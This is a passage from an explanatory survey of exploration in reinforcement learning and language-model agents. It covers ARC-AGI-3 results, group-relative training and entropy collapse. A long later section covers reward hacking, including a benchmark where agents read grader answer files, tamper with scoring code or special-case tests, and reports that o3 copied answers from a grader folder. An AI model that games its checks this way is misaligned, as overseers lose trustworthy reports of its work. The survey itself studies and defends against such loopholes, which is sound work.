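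The highest newer scores are close to the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results*, a list that runs to 20 November 2026, has GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46%. These scores may not be comparable with the 62.7%, because the list has a single column for ARC-AGI-3 and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that results can come from either harness. Some other models on the list scored far lower, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81%, Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.82% and Muse Spark Open at 0.42%.

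Smaller models can still be useful with the right interface. The Duck, an agent in which a 27-billion-parameter model explores each game by writing and running Python code, won the first milestone prize in a contest for open-source agents (ARC Prize, 2026). Its developers found that hand-built tools hurt performance. The runner-up, by contrast, added a fixed rule that stops the agent from clicking on a type of object that has never reacted. This rule is similar to the graph explorer's record of tested actions, but simpler.

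A near-perfect score does not show that language models explore well in general. The games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike many real tasks. Developers may also have trained their models on similar games, as the foundation believes they did for its two earlier benchmarks.

### Measuring exploration errors directly

An agent can fail a game because it looked in too few places or because it didn't use what it had found, and the failure alone doesn't show which. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, designed a test that separates the two. The agent moves through a grid and sees only the cells it has visited and the directions open from them. Some cells contain tasks, each with prerequisites. For example, the agent may have to complete both A and B before C, or only one of them. It succeeds when it completes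 a final goal.

The tasks have abstract symbols instead of names. If they were called "tomato sauce" and "pasta", the model could guess the order from general knowledge, and the test would no longer measure what it learned from the grid.

At each step, a task is *pending* if the agent knows where it is and has met its prerequisites. What the agent should do follows from the situation:

| Situation | Sensible moves |
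|---|---|
| Nothing is pending | Explore unvisited cells |
| The final goal is pending | Go to the goal |
| Another task is pending, no reachable cell is unvisited | Go to a pending task |
| Another task is pending, some cells are unvisited | Either |

A move is an error if it neither enters one of these target cells nor gets closer to any of them. That rule is not enough on its own. An agent halfway between two unvisited cells could step left and right forever, and every step would bring it closer to one of them. Park and colleagues therefore also compute a *stale score* for the moves since the agent last made progress,

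$$S_t = c_t + e_t + n_t$$

where $c_t$ is the number of closed loops in the agent's path, $e_t$ counts every crossing of the same link beyond the second, and $n_t$ counts every visit to the same cell beyond the second. If several targets exist and $S_t$ goes up, the move is an error. An agent that steps back and forth between two cells makes its first error on the third crossing. One return trip is free, because even a good explorer has to back out of dead ends.

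Errors in the first situation count as exploration errors, errors in the second and third as exploitation errors, and errors in the last as both. The method divides each total by the number of steps on which that kind of move made sense. It needs only the agent's path and doesn't assume one correct strategy.

Across 13 models, a linear fit to the logarithm of exploration error explained 94.7% of the variation in success rates ($R^2 = 0.947$), compared with 0.6% for exploitation error. The best models succeeded in every episode, but two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, behaved differently. In the second half of an episode, Gemini explored more, while Opus avoided unvisited cells even when going through them would not have lengthened its route.

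The contrast between 94.7% and 0.6% partly reflects the design of the test. An agent must find tasks before it can complete them, so an agent that finds none has few chances to make an exploitation error. Stronger models may also be better at everything, so the correlation alone doesn't show that better exploration would make a weak model succeed. But Park and colleagues report that giving agents an explicit list of visited cells, unvisited cells and open tasks substantially reduced both kinds of error, which fits the ARC-AGI-3 results on memory.

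In other tests, models stopped exploring too early. *Failing to Explore* (2026) compared language models with simple programs that explore for a while and then exploit what they have found. The programs did better on every task and with every budget. In a search for the highest point of a hidden curve, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, often settled on a local peak and spent most of its remaining queries nearby, as a greedy search would.

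*Look Before You Leap* (2026) put agents into three text environments for up to 100 steps without giving them a task, and measured what share of the important places, objects and states they found, which is a form of state coverage. A fixed small model then attempted tasks using what each agent had learned. Existing models explored poorly, and poor exploration could make the later tasks go worse than no exploration. So exploring first helps only if the agent finds things that matter for the task.

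### When every rollout fails

Better notes can help an agent within one attempt, but they don't change the model. To improve the model, developers often train it on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a known result or code with tests. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

A common algorithm is *group relative policy optimisation*, which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each problem, the model produces a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The *advantage* of rollout $i$ is

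$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and training makes the tokens of a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. With one success among 16 rollouts, the mean is 1/16 and the standard deviation is 0.24. The successful rollout gets an advantage of 3.87, and each failure gets −0.26.

If all rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The group then teaches the model nothing about the problem. The same happens when all rollouts succeed. If each rollout succeeds independently with probability $p$, the share of groups without a signal is $(1-p)^G + p^G$. For 16 rollouts:

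| Success rate | Groups without a signal |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.8% |
| 0.1% | 98.4% |
| 1% | 85.1% |
| 10% | 18.5% |
| 50% | 0.003% |
| 90% | 18.5% |
| 99% | 85.1% |

At a success rate of 1%, about 85% of groups of 16 therefore provide no learning signal. With groups of 64, that share falls to 53%, but each group uses four times as many rollouts, so the benefit is smaller than it seems. 6,400 rollouts produce about 59 useful groups of 16 or 47 useful groups of 64, with an average of 64 successes either way.

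One remedy is to discard the empty groups and keep sampling until a batch contains only useful ones. *DAPO* (Yu et al., 2025) did this, and the accuracy of its 32-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, rose from 42% to 50%. This stops empty groups from diluting the updates, but it doesn't produce successes on problems the model never solves, which drop out of training.

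### Entropy collapse

Successful training can also make later discoveries less likely. The *entropy* of a policy,

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\log \pi(a|s)$$

is high when the model spreads its choices over many options and zero when it always makes the same one. During training on checkable answers it often falls quickly towards zero. This is *entropy collapse*.

Suppose a model starts a problem with method A 90% of the time and method B 10% of the time. On easy problems, A succeeds in 60% of attempts and B in 40%, so training shifts the model towards A until it chooses B only 1% of the time. On a hard problem, A never works and B works once in ten attempts. The training that improved the model on easy problems has therefore cut its success rate on the hard one from 1% to 0.1%. The share of groups of 16 attempts that contain no success, and so give the model nothing to learn from, has risen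 from 85% to 98%.

Cui and colleagues measured this trade in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025). Across many runs without any entropy control, performance $R$ closely followed

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ that depend on the model and the data. Performance improves as entropy falls, and stops at $b - a$ when no entropy is left. Most of the gain came early in training, along with most of the loss of entropy. The formula describes runs of one kind, so it doesn't follow that keeping entropy high would raise the limit. A model that writes random text has very high entropy and solves nothing.

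The entropy of an agent's text can also be a misleading measure of exploration, which depends on variety in the agent's actions. A model can phrase its reasoning in many ways and still click the same button every time.

### Does training find new solutions?

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. They mostly argue about *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its pass@k on that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$.

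Suppose a base model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 1% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 has risen from 10.5% to 45%. But with 11 or more attempts per problem, the base model has a higher average chance of solving a problem at least once. With 256 attempts, that average is 96% for the base model, while the trained model's can't exceed 50%.

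In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when given few attempts, but the base models caught up and overtook them when given many. In one comparison on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the base model solved every problem the trained model did, plus four more. This suggests that training mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, and loses some of the rare ones.

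However, using large $k$ as the standard can count lucky guesses as successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has a 64% chance of finding the right one within 1,024 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen et al., 2025) therefore counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, as judged by another language model. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME even with many attempts. The result depends on how well the judge spots bad reasoning, but some correction for lucky answers is necessary.

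*ProRL* (Liu, Diao et al., 2025) provides the strongest evidence that training can find new solutions. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The trained model solved some puzzles that the original model failed to solve no matter how many times it tried. The gains were largest on tasks where the original model had been weakest.

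These findings are compatible. Base models have seen a great deal of competition mathematics, so they can already find many solutions within a few hundred attempts, while artificial puzzles leave more for training to discover. The distinction between sharpening and discovering is also one of degree. A base model with a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem would almost certainly fail in 1,024 attempts, even though it could produce the solution. Training can't reinforce that solution directly until it appears in a rollout. But practice on easier problems may teach the model steps that raise the chance to one in a hundred, and then successes can appear often enough for the group-relative advantage to reinforce them.

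### Making success less rare

*Entropy control* is meant to keep rare options from disappearing. Many algorithms stop reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ in an update. With ε = 0.2, an option at 1% can rise only to about 1.2%, while an option at 90% can reach 100%. DAPO raised the upper limit to 0.28 and left the lower one at 0.2, which slowed the loss of entropy. This change alone improved accuracy on AIME 2024 by about two points. ProRL also penalised the model for drifting from a reference copy, and periodically replaced the copy with the current model so that learning could continue. These methods preserve alternatives the model already has, but higher entropy only makes the failures more varied if none of those alternatives works.

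A *curriculum* chooses problems by difficulty instead. This helps because four groups in five carry a signal at a 10% success rate, but only about one in seven do at 1% (see the table of success rates). As the model improves, harder problems move into the useful range. However, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) found in *POPE* that mixing easy and hard problems could hold back progress on the hard ones, because training concentrated on what the model could already solve.

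Starting from *partial solutions* worked better. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right 63% of the time. It then solves the whole problem in about 1% of attempts. If the first five steps are already written, it succeeds in about 10%, and the share of empty groups drops from 85% to 19%. The backward algorithm in Go-Explore uses the same idea, starting the agent near the end of a known route. In *POPE*, the model trained on hard problems with the opening of a correct solution attached. What it learned carried over to the same problems without the opening, so it solved problems that it could not solve after ordinary training. The method needs a correct solution from a person or a stronger model, so it can't help with problems that nobody has solved.

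*Novelty bonuses* give a signal even when all rollouts fail. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) rewarded a model for final answers that had rarely come up before, much like the count bonus in the earlier section. But the group-relative formula can distort this signal. Suppose all 16 rollouts are wrong, and 15 give a familiar answer while one gives a new answer, which earns a bonus of 0.01. If the bonus is part of the reward, dividing by the standard deviation cancels its size, and the new wrong answer gets an advantage of 3.87, the same as a single correct answer would. Adding the bonus after this division, or leaving the division out, avoids the problem.

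Counting final answers also misses new reasoning that leads to an answer the model has already given. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls et al., 2025) instead measures novelty from the model's internal activations. On AIME 2024, a model trained with this measure did as well with 80 attempts as a model with ordinary group-relative training did with 256.

Another approach is to have a smaller, faster model explore. *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026) uses a "scout", a small neural network that sees the state of a game as symbols and learns with standard reinforcement learning. The scout can play far more episodes than a language model in the same time, and its successful episodes can then serve as training examples for the language model. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, a scout can reach a success quickly, while a model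 that writes a page of reasoning before each move would need a great deal of computation. But the scout needs an environment with a compact symbolic state and a fixed list of actions. It also starts without the language model's general knowledge, so in a task like Deep Sea it would need the same million episodes as any other random explorer.

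## Whether exploration leads agents to loopholes

Training on rare successes reinforces whatever the scoring program counts as a success. Suppose one rollout in a group of 16 passes because it used a loophole, a flaw that lets an agent score without doing the intended task. It gets the same advantage of 3.87 as a correct solution would. The methods in the earlier sections all help agents find rare successes, so they might also help agents find loopholes. The argument for this has four steps:

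1. The task that the designer implemented differs from the one the designer intended.
2. Some reachable states, or sequences of actions, score well only because of that difference.
3. An agent that explores more widely reaches more of them.
4. Training then reinforces whatever scored, so the agent comes to use the loophole regularly.

### Testing the four steps

The first step holds for nearly every environment, and sparse rewards widen the difference because designers replace them with something easier to learn from. Dharna and colleagues give the example of NetHack, a game in which the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and return to the surface. Agents almost never manage this, so designers usually reward the game score, which also rises when the agent kills monsters or collects gold. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed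 monsters repeatedly. The sparse reward led to this loophole because designers had substituted the score for it, while the agents themselves explored too little.

An exploration bonus also adds its own mismatch between the reward and the intended goal. The Pokémon Red agent, for example, collected novelty rewards from water and flowers.

The second step often fails because many differences do no harm. Pan and colleagues (2022) built imperfect rewards for nine settings, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five, according to *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022).

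The third step depends on how often the agent comes across the loophole. If this happens with probability $p$ in each episode, the agent finds it at least once in $n$ episodes with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. For a loophole that comes up once in 100,000 episodes:

| Episodes | Chance of finding the loophole |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% |

A designer who watches 100 trial runs will almost certainly see nothing wrong, but an agent trained for a million episodes will hit the loophole about ten times, even without a clever exploration method. Making $p$, the chance of hitting the loophole in one episode, ten times larger has about the same effect as training for ten times as long.

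Wider exploration doesn't increase $p$ for every loophole, either. Suppose the wall in the two-row maze gives way after the agent walks into it ten times in a row. An agent that keeps heading east towards the exit finds this flaw in its first episode. A uniformly random agent standing at the wall makes ten moves east in a row with probability $4^{-10}$, about one in a million. The random agent would, however, soon find a flaw in the top row that the agent heading east would never find.

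The fourth step depends on what else earns a reward. Suppose the agent finds the loophole once in 100,000 episodes and the intended solution once in a million, and both earn 1. Its first success then has a 10/11 chance, or 91%, of being the loophole, and training makes the loophole more common after that. But if the agent already solves the task properly in half of its episodes, a rollout that uses the loophole gets no larger advantage than a proper solution, so training doesn't favor the loophole unless it scores more. Loopholes are therefore most dangerous when the intended reward is very sparse, which is also when designers most need wide exploration.

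### Hackable rewards

Dharna and colleagues distinguish flaws in the reward from flaws in the environment. The simulated bicycle that rode in circles had a flawed reward. In a flawed environment, the reward may describe the right outcome, but a bug or missing rule lets the agent reach it the wrong way. The usual fix is to change whichever one is flawed.

The line between a flaw in the environment and a flaw in the reward isn't always clear. In one StarCraft II experiment, agents learned to run out of the area in which the training program controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over their units and fought competently, so the agents' reward went up. Under Dharna and colleagues' classification, this was a flaw in the environment because the researchers changed the boundary, but it would have been a flaw in the reward if they had penalised the agents for leaving.

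For rewards, Skalse and colleagues give a formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the average returns of policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. The pair is *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In other words, switching from one policy to the other raises the first reward and lowers the second. Usually one of these rewards is the *true reward*, which measures what the designer wants, and the other is the *proxy* that the agent trains on.

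In one example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy reward counts only the attic.

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 0 | 2 |

The first policy earns more proxy reward even though it leaves more rooms dirty, so the pair of reward functions is hackable. If the proxy also gives a reward of 1 for cleaning the bedroom, the pair is no longer hackable. The robot may still neglect the kitchen, but no change that increases its proxy reward reduces the number of clean rooms.

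A proxy reward that ignores small differences in value can also be safe or unsafe, depending on the true values. Suppose the proxy gives 1 for each room cleaned, while the true values of cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2. This pair is unhackable, because raising the proxy reward never lowers the true reward. If the kitchen is worth 3, cleaning the attic and bedroom earns more proxy reward than cleaning the kitchen alone (2 versus 1) but has less true value (2.5 versus 3).

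These cases are safe only if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. If it can choose at random, the proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom also becomes hackable. A robot that cleans the attic in 60% of episodes and no other room averages 0.6 under both rewards. One that cleans the attic in 50% of episodes and the kitchen in all of them averages 0.5 under the proxy but 1.5 under the true reward.

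Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If the agent may use any stochastic policy, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies the same way or if one of them gives every policy the same return. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy doesn't avoid the problem.

Almost every proxy is hackable under this definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes as canonical but particularly strict. One bad pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, however small the loss and however unlikely the agent is to try either policy. The theorem therefore supports the second step of the argument but leaves the third and fourth open.

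However, a long period without hacking is weak evidence that an agent won't hack later. Skalse and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which the proxy and true rewards rose together at first, but then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

### Errors in a learned world model

Some agents train or plan in a *world model*, a learned approximation of how the environment responds to actions. Any error in the model can become a loophole. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent entirely inside a neural network's imitation of the shooting game Doom. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting at all in some rollouts, and it could make fireballs disappear as they formed, neither of which is possible in the real game.

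*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends Skalse and colleagues' definition to such errors. It keeps the reward fixed and compares two transition models, which give the probability of each next state. The pair is *exploitable* if one policy is better than another under the first model but worse under the second.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of its attempts to cross a river by bridge and 20% of its attempts to wade across. Its model was trained on very few attempts at wading and predicts that wading succeeds 95% of the time. The model therefore ranks wading above the bridge, although the bridge is much better.

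The main result resembles the one for rewards. On large sets of policies, such as all policies that may change over time, exploitation is essentially unavoidable unless the two models rank the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. If the designer limits the agent to a finite list of policies, there is always a useful, unhackable proxy reward, apart from degenerate cases, but the same conditions don't guarantee a useful, unhackable world model. This is because a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards but depends on transition probabilities in a more complicated way, since each transition affects all later ones.

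The paper's more encouraging result is for a relaxed definition that tolerates small errors. Under this definition, the agent can avoid exploitation if it looks no further ahead than a limit called the safe horizon.

Searching more widely within a world model makes the model's errors more dangerous. Suppose all plans are equally good, and the model's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The planner will overrate the plan it picks by about 1.5 on average if it compares ten plans, and by about 3.2 if it compares 1,000, because a larger set of plans is likely to include larger overestimates.

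Exploration in the real environment has the opposite effect. If the robot wades into the river 20 times and gets across four times, the new data can correct the world model's estimate.

### Loopholes within reach of greedy search

For most known loopholes, nobody has repeated the training with less exploration to see whether the agent would still find them. The best evidence is usually what the agent had to do before the loophole gave any reward.

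CoastRunners is a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the track. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent on this score and expected it to learn to finish the race. Instead, it found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared, as Dharna and colleagues recount. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored 20% more than human players on average.

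An agent can reach this loophole by greedy improvement. Each target gives an immediate reward, and the agent gets slightly more if it adjusts its turn so that the boat arrives just as the targets reappear. The agent only has to find the lagoon, and then following the reward leads it into the loop.

StarCraft II agents found a similar loophole in another experiment. Part of their reward came from damaging an enemy's health or shield, but units of one race, the Protoss, regenerate their shields. Instead of destroying these units, the agents let the shields recover and attacked again. Suppose a unit has 100 points of health and 50 of shield, and each point of damage earns 1. Destroying it immediately earns 150, while letting the shield recover four times first earns 350. The agent needs no special exploration method to discover this, because every attack earns reward even though the kill is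 delayed.

In both cases the reward was flawed, and the agent followed frequent rewards to a result the designers didn't want. Less exploration would probably not have prevented either result.

### Loopholes that took a wider search

The agents in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment exploited a series of flaws in their simulated physical world. At first the play area had no boundary, so the hiders picked up a wall, ran away with it and kept running. After the researchers enclosed the area, the hiders learned to barricade themselves in with blocks, and the seekers learned to climb over with ramps.

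Later loopholes depended on these skills. The seekers brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box and "surfed" it to the hiders' shelter. The simulator allowed this because agents could push themselves along even when they weren't on the ground. The hiders found that they could push a ramp through the outer wall at a certain angle, putting it out of the seekers' reach.

Greedy improvement against a fixed opponent would probably not have led the hide-and-seek agents to box surfing, because box surfing takes several steps that bring no reward on their own. Competition kept the agents exploring, since each new defence made the old way of winning less useful. They had no novelty bonus in this account, so an agent can explore widely without a method designed for exploration.

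A search method called evolution strategies found a bug in the Atari game Q\*bert. The method makes many randomly altered copies of a neural network, lets each copy play, and moves the network towards the copies that scored best. Each copy keeps its changes for the whole episode, so the random exploration is persistent, much as it is when an agent draws its value estimates once per episode. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), the bug raised the best known score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, didn't know about the bug after decades of play.

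Earlier results suggest that other learning agents had missed the bug. The bug was also hard to trigger reliably. In *Back to Basics* (2018), the original study, the same trained network scored low in 22 of 30 test runs with different starting conditions. But evolution strategies also follow the score greedily from one generation to the next, so this case doesn't separate the effect of random variation from that of selection.

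Batra and colleagues deliberately searched for unusual behaviour, using a quality-diversity method to find as many ways as possible for a simulated humanoid to move. They also removed the rule that ends an episode when the robot falls. The robot immediately fell over and pushed itself along with its hips, while its feet hardly ever touched the ground. They had expected that it couldn't move forward without its feet touching the ground. A search that only improved an upright walk would have been unlikely to find this behaviour.

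The strongest case for the argument comes from NetHack's *oracle task*. The agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a character called the Oracle, deep in the dungeon, and nothing before that. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, added a second reward based on a language model's knowledge:

1. They showed Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter language model, pairs of short messages from the game, and asked which one it preferred.
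2. They trained a reward model to agree with these preferences, so that the agent would earn more for messages such as "The door opens."
3. They reduced the reward each time the same message recurred in an episode, much as an episodic count bonus does.
4. They trained the agent on this reward together with the task's own.

No earlier method had made meaningful progress on the task without human demonstrations, but this agent succeeded in about 30% of its attempts (Dharna and colleagues report 40%). Klissarov and colleagues found that the agent almost never left the first level.

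Instead, the agent survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose flesh causes hallucinations. It killed the mold, ate it and then stayed near another monster without attacking it. Hallucination makes monsters look like other characters, and eventually this one looked like the Oracle. The environment checked only whether a character that looked like the Oracle was nearby, so it counted this as success.

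An agent trained on the task reward alone didn't find this loophole. It would have had to survive, find the right monster, eat it and hold back from attacking, all without any reward. The language model's reward helped the agent survive long enough to do these things. Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers suspected this reward allowed deeper exploration, which exposed the agent to rarer parts of the game.

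But two further experiments weaken the conclusion that better exploration leads to loopholes. When Klissarov and colleagues reworded the instructions to Llama 2 with little change in meaning, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and find the real Oracle. And when they counted only successes in which the agent wasn't hallucinating, it still performed well, though its success rate was lower. So the second reward made both the loophole and the intended solution reachable, and small details of training determined which one the agent learned.

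### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

Cases like these can show that a loophole exists, but not how often agents use one. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured this for 13 language models working as agents with a command line, Python and file access. The four families of tasks are building a data pipeline, investigating log files, speeding up a program and reconstructing damaged records. Each family has six steps. Agents attempted the steps separately and in chains of up to seven tasks, where each task needs the results of the one before.

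An honest solution exists for each task, but so do shortcuts. The instructions don't mention cheating or monitoring. A program outside the agent's workspace checks whether the result is correct, and a separate set of rules searches the agent's log for six kinds of exploit:

- **Leakage:** reading the answer from a file that isn't part of the task.
- **Tampering:** changing the code or settings that measure the result.
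- **Sequence manipulation:** skipping a required step or inventing its output.
- **Proxy gaming:** satisfying a shallow check, such as one that looks only at the format.
- **Special-casing:** writing code that works only for the visible tests.
- **Denial of evaluation:** trying to crash or block the grader.

In one log-file task, an honest solution takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 model listed the files in its workspace, found a folder of grader data, and copied the answer from it in two calls. Thaman notes that METR, which evaluates AI systems, also reported reward hacking by o3 in its tests. A run can be both correct and an exploit, so the benchmark has separate rates for correct answers and exploits. Thaman checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand and found three false alarms and no missed exploits.

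Each task also has a harder variant that has the same shortcuts but takes more work to solve honestly. The table shows exploit rates for six of the models.

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder variants |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

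The most informative comparison is between the two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1-Zero, which share an architecture and the same initial training on text. Developers then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers, and R1-Zero with reinforcement learning. On the standard tasks, R1-Zero's exploit rate was 13.9% (95% confidence interval 10.0% to 18.5%), and V3's was 0.6% (0.1% to 2.6%).

The smaller differences are less reliable. Each model completed 240 separately scored steps and 35 chains, so V3's rate corresponds to only one or two exploits. Thaman also reports rates of 0.4% to 0.8% for V3 in the four families, but with these sample sizes no family could have more than 95 results, so a single exploit would put a family's rate above 1%.

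Thaman *hardened* the environment by randomising intermediate outputs, adding explicit checks of each step, protecting the grader and its files, and limiting which files the agent could read. Averaged over all models and tasks, the exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate hardly changed (83.2% before and 82.8% after). Protecting the evaluation reduced exploits by 41.5% on its own, and limiting file access reduced them by 36.9%. The models were the same in both conditions, so the improvement came from removing loopholes or making them harder to use.

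The increase on harder variants fits the earlier calculation about rare successes. Successful honest solutions took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard variants and 23 on the harder ones, so shortcuts saved more work on the harder ones. In chains, exploits rose sharply at length five, where the agent first has to produce something it can't check for itself.

However, none of this evidence isolates the effect of exploration. The DeepSeek models differ in their whole training after the initial stage, and Thaman treats the comparison as observational. Reinforcement learning makes a model try things and learn from the results, but it also changes the model's capabilities and what it has learned about acceptable behaviour. Within OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the models with more emphasis on reinforcement learning for reasoning also had higher exploit rates, but these comparisons have the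 same problem.

The benchmark also measures whether an agent uses a loophole, not how widely it has searched. Two agents could explore identically, listing the same folder and noticing the same answer file, and only one might copy it. In runs where the model's reasoning was visible, 72% of exploits came with an explicit justification, often efficiency. This suggests that many agents recognised the shortcut before choosing it.

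A cleaner experiment would train copies of one model with the same reward and number of rollouts, varying only an exploration setting, such as the size of a novelty bonus. It would then count how many copies found each loophole and how many kept using it.

### When exploration leads out of a loophole

An agent can also use a loophole because it has explored too little to find anything better. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) encountered this in *SAGE* when they trained a language model to rewrite search queries. The reward was a score from 0 to 1 for how well the search engine ranked its first ten results.

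The original queries already worked well, scoring 0.663 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from several documents. Many sensible rewrites scored lower because the search engine was sensitive to small changes in wording. Models trained with earlier methods therefore tended to copy the query unchanged. One of those methods further encouraged copying by including an instruction to keep the query if the model couldn't find a better one.

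Wang and colleagues changed the instructions to encourage new queries, and then also subtracted a fixed penalty whenever the model copied the original.

| Training condition | Search score | Queries changed |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to keep the query unless a better one exists | 0.671 | 50.9% |
| Instructions that encourage new queries | 0.694 | 95.1% |
| The same, with a penalty for copying | 0.692 | 99.8% |

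The penalty changes the reward, so the last row doesn't show the effect of exploration alone. (Wang and colleagues give the penalty's size as 0.05 in one place and 0.02 in another.) But the new instructions produced the whole improvement without the penalty. Adding it lowered the score slightly, perhaps because some queries were already as good as they could be.

The copying that Wang and colleagues call reward hacking is closer to a case of deceptive reward. The score measured search quality directly, and copying a good query does give good results. The model had settled on a reasonable option that most small changes made worse, and more exploration led it to a better one.

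A Minecraft agent is a clearer example of a loophole. According to Dharna and colleagues, researchers at OpenAI rewarded it for obtaining items on the way to harder goals, such as a diamond. The agent could make an item appear without crafting it by selecting a recipe and quickly closing the inventory. It earned the reward for a crafting table this way, but the table was unusable, so the agent couldn't make a pickaxe.

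The agent learned this trick when it started from a model trained on a broad collection of human play, but not when it started from a version trained only on the first few minutes of each game, when players make these basic tools. The researchers think the second version was better at crafting real items, and so reached the later rewards often enough that the trick was no longer worthwhile. For example, if each of ten items in a sequence earns a reward of 1, faking the first earns 1 and ends the sequence, while crafting all ten earns 10.

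More exploration can stop an agent from exploiting a loophole only if the intended behaviour scores higher, as it does in Minecraft. In CoastRunners, circling the lagoon earns more points than a boat can get by finishing the course normally, so an agent that had tried every route would still circle the lagoon.

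## Checking an environment and a solution for loopholes

Exploration won't reliably lead an agent away from a loophole, so the designer has to check both the environment and the agent's solution. The table lists eight checks in the order a designer would carry them out. Each check misses something that another can find.

| Stage | Check | Finds | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Random agents and a graph of game states | Levels that agents can pass by chance, crashes | Long patterns, such as one key pressed 100 times |
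| Before training | Simple scripts and invalid inputs | Wins by repetition, errors that count as success | Flaws that take several skills to reach |
| Before training | Agents that seek new states | Holes in walls, places with no way out | Wrong scores in places that look normal |
| During training | A separate measure of the intended task | Reward that rises without progress | Flaws that raise both numbers |
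| During training | Limits on what the agent may touch | Known dangerous actions | Loopholes nobody has thought of |
| After training | Replay in a corrected or varied environment | Solutions that depend on a flaw | Flaws that the new version still has |
| After training | A held-out test | Solutions that fit only the training tasks | Flaws that both sets of tasks share |
| After training | Reading the best-scoring attempts | Loopholes that beat honest work | Loopholes that score the same as honest work |

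### Random agents and state graphs

The makers of the ARC-AGI-3 games wanted levels that an agent can't pass by luck. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, each game went through a series of automatic tests:

1. A random agent played for up to 50,000 steps, as a basic check for levels that are easy to win by accident.
2. A random agent played for 1,000,000 steps. Every level had to remain unbeaten except the first, an intentionally easy tutorial.
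3. Another million-step run covered all levels and looked for crashes, invalid frames and other rare defects.
4. The software replayed recorded wins and losses to confirm that the same actions always had the same result.

Even if a random run never solves a level, the chance of solving it randomly may still exceed the foundation's limit of 1 in 10,000. If one attempt lasts 200 steps, a million steps contain 5,000 attempts, and 5,000 failures show with 95% confidence only that the chance of success is below about 6 in 10,000. Confirming the foundation's limit by sampling would take about 30,000 failed attempts.

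It therefore also built a graph of the states in each level. If the graph is complete, the chance $P(s)$ that a random agent wins from state $s$ follows from

$$P(s) = \frac{1}{|A(s)|}\sum_{a \in A(s)} P(s_a)$$

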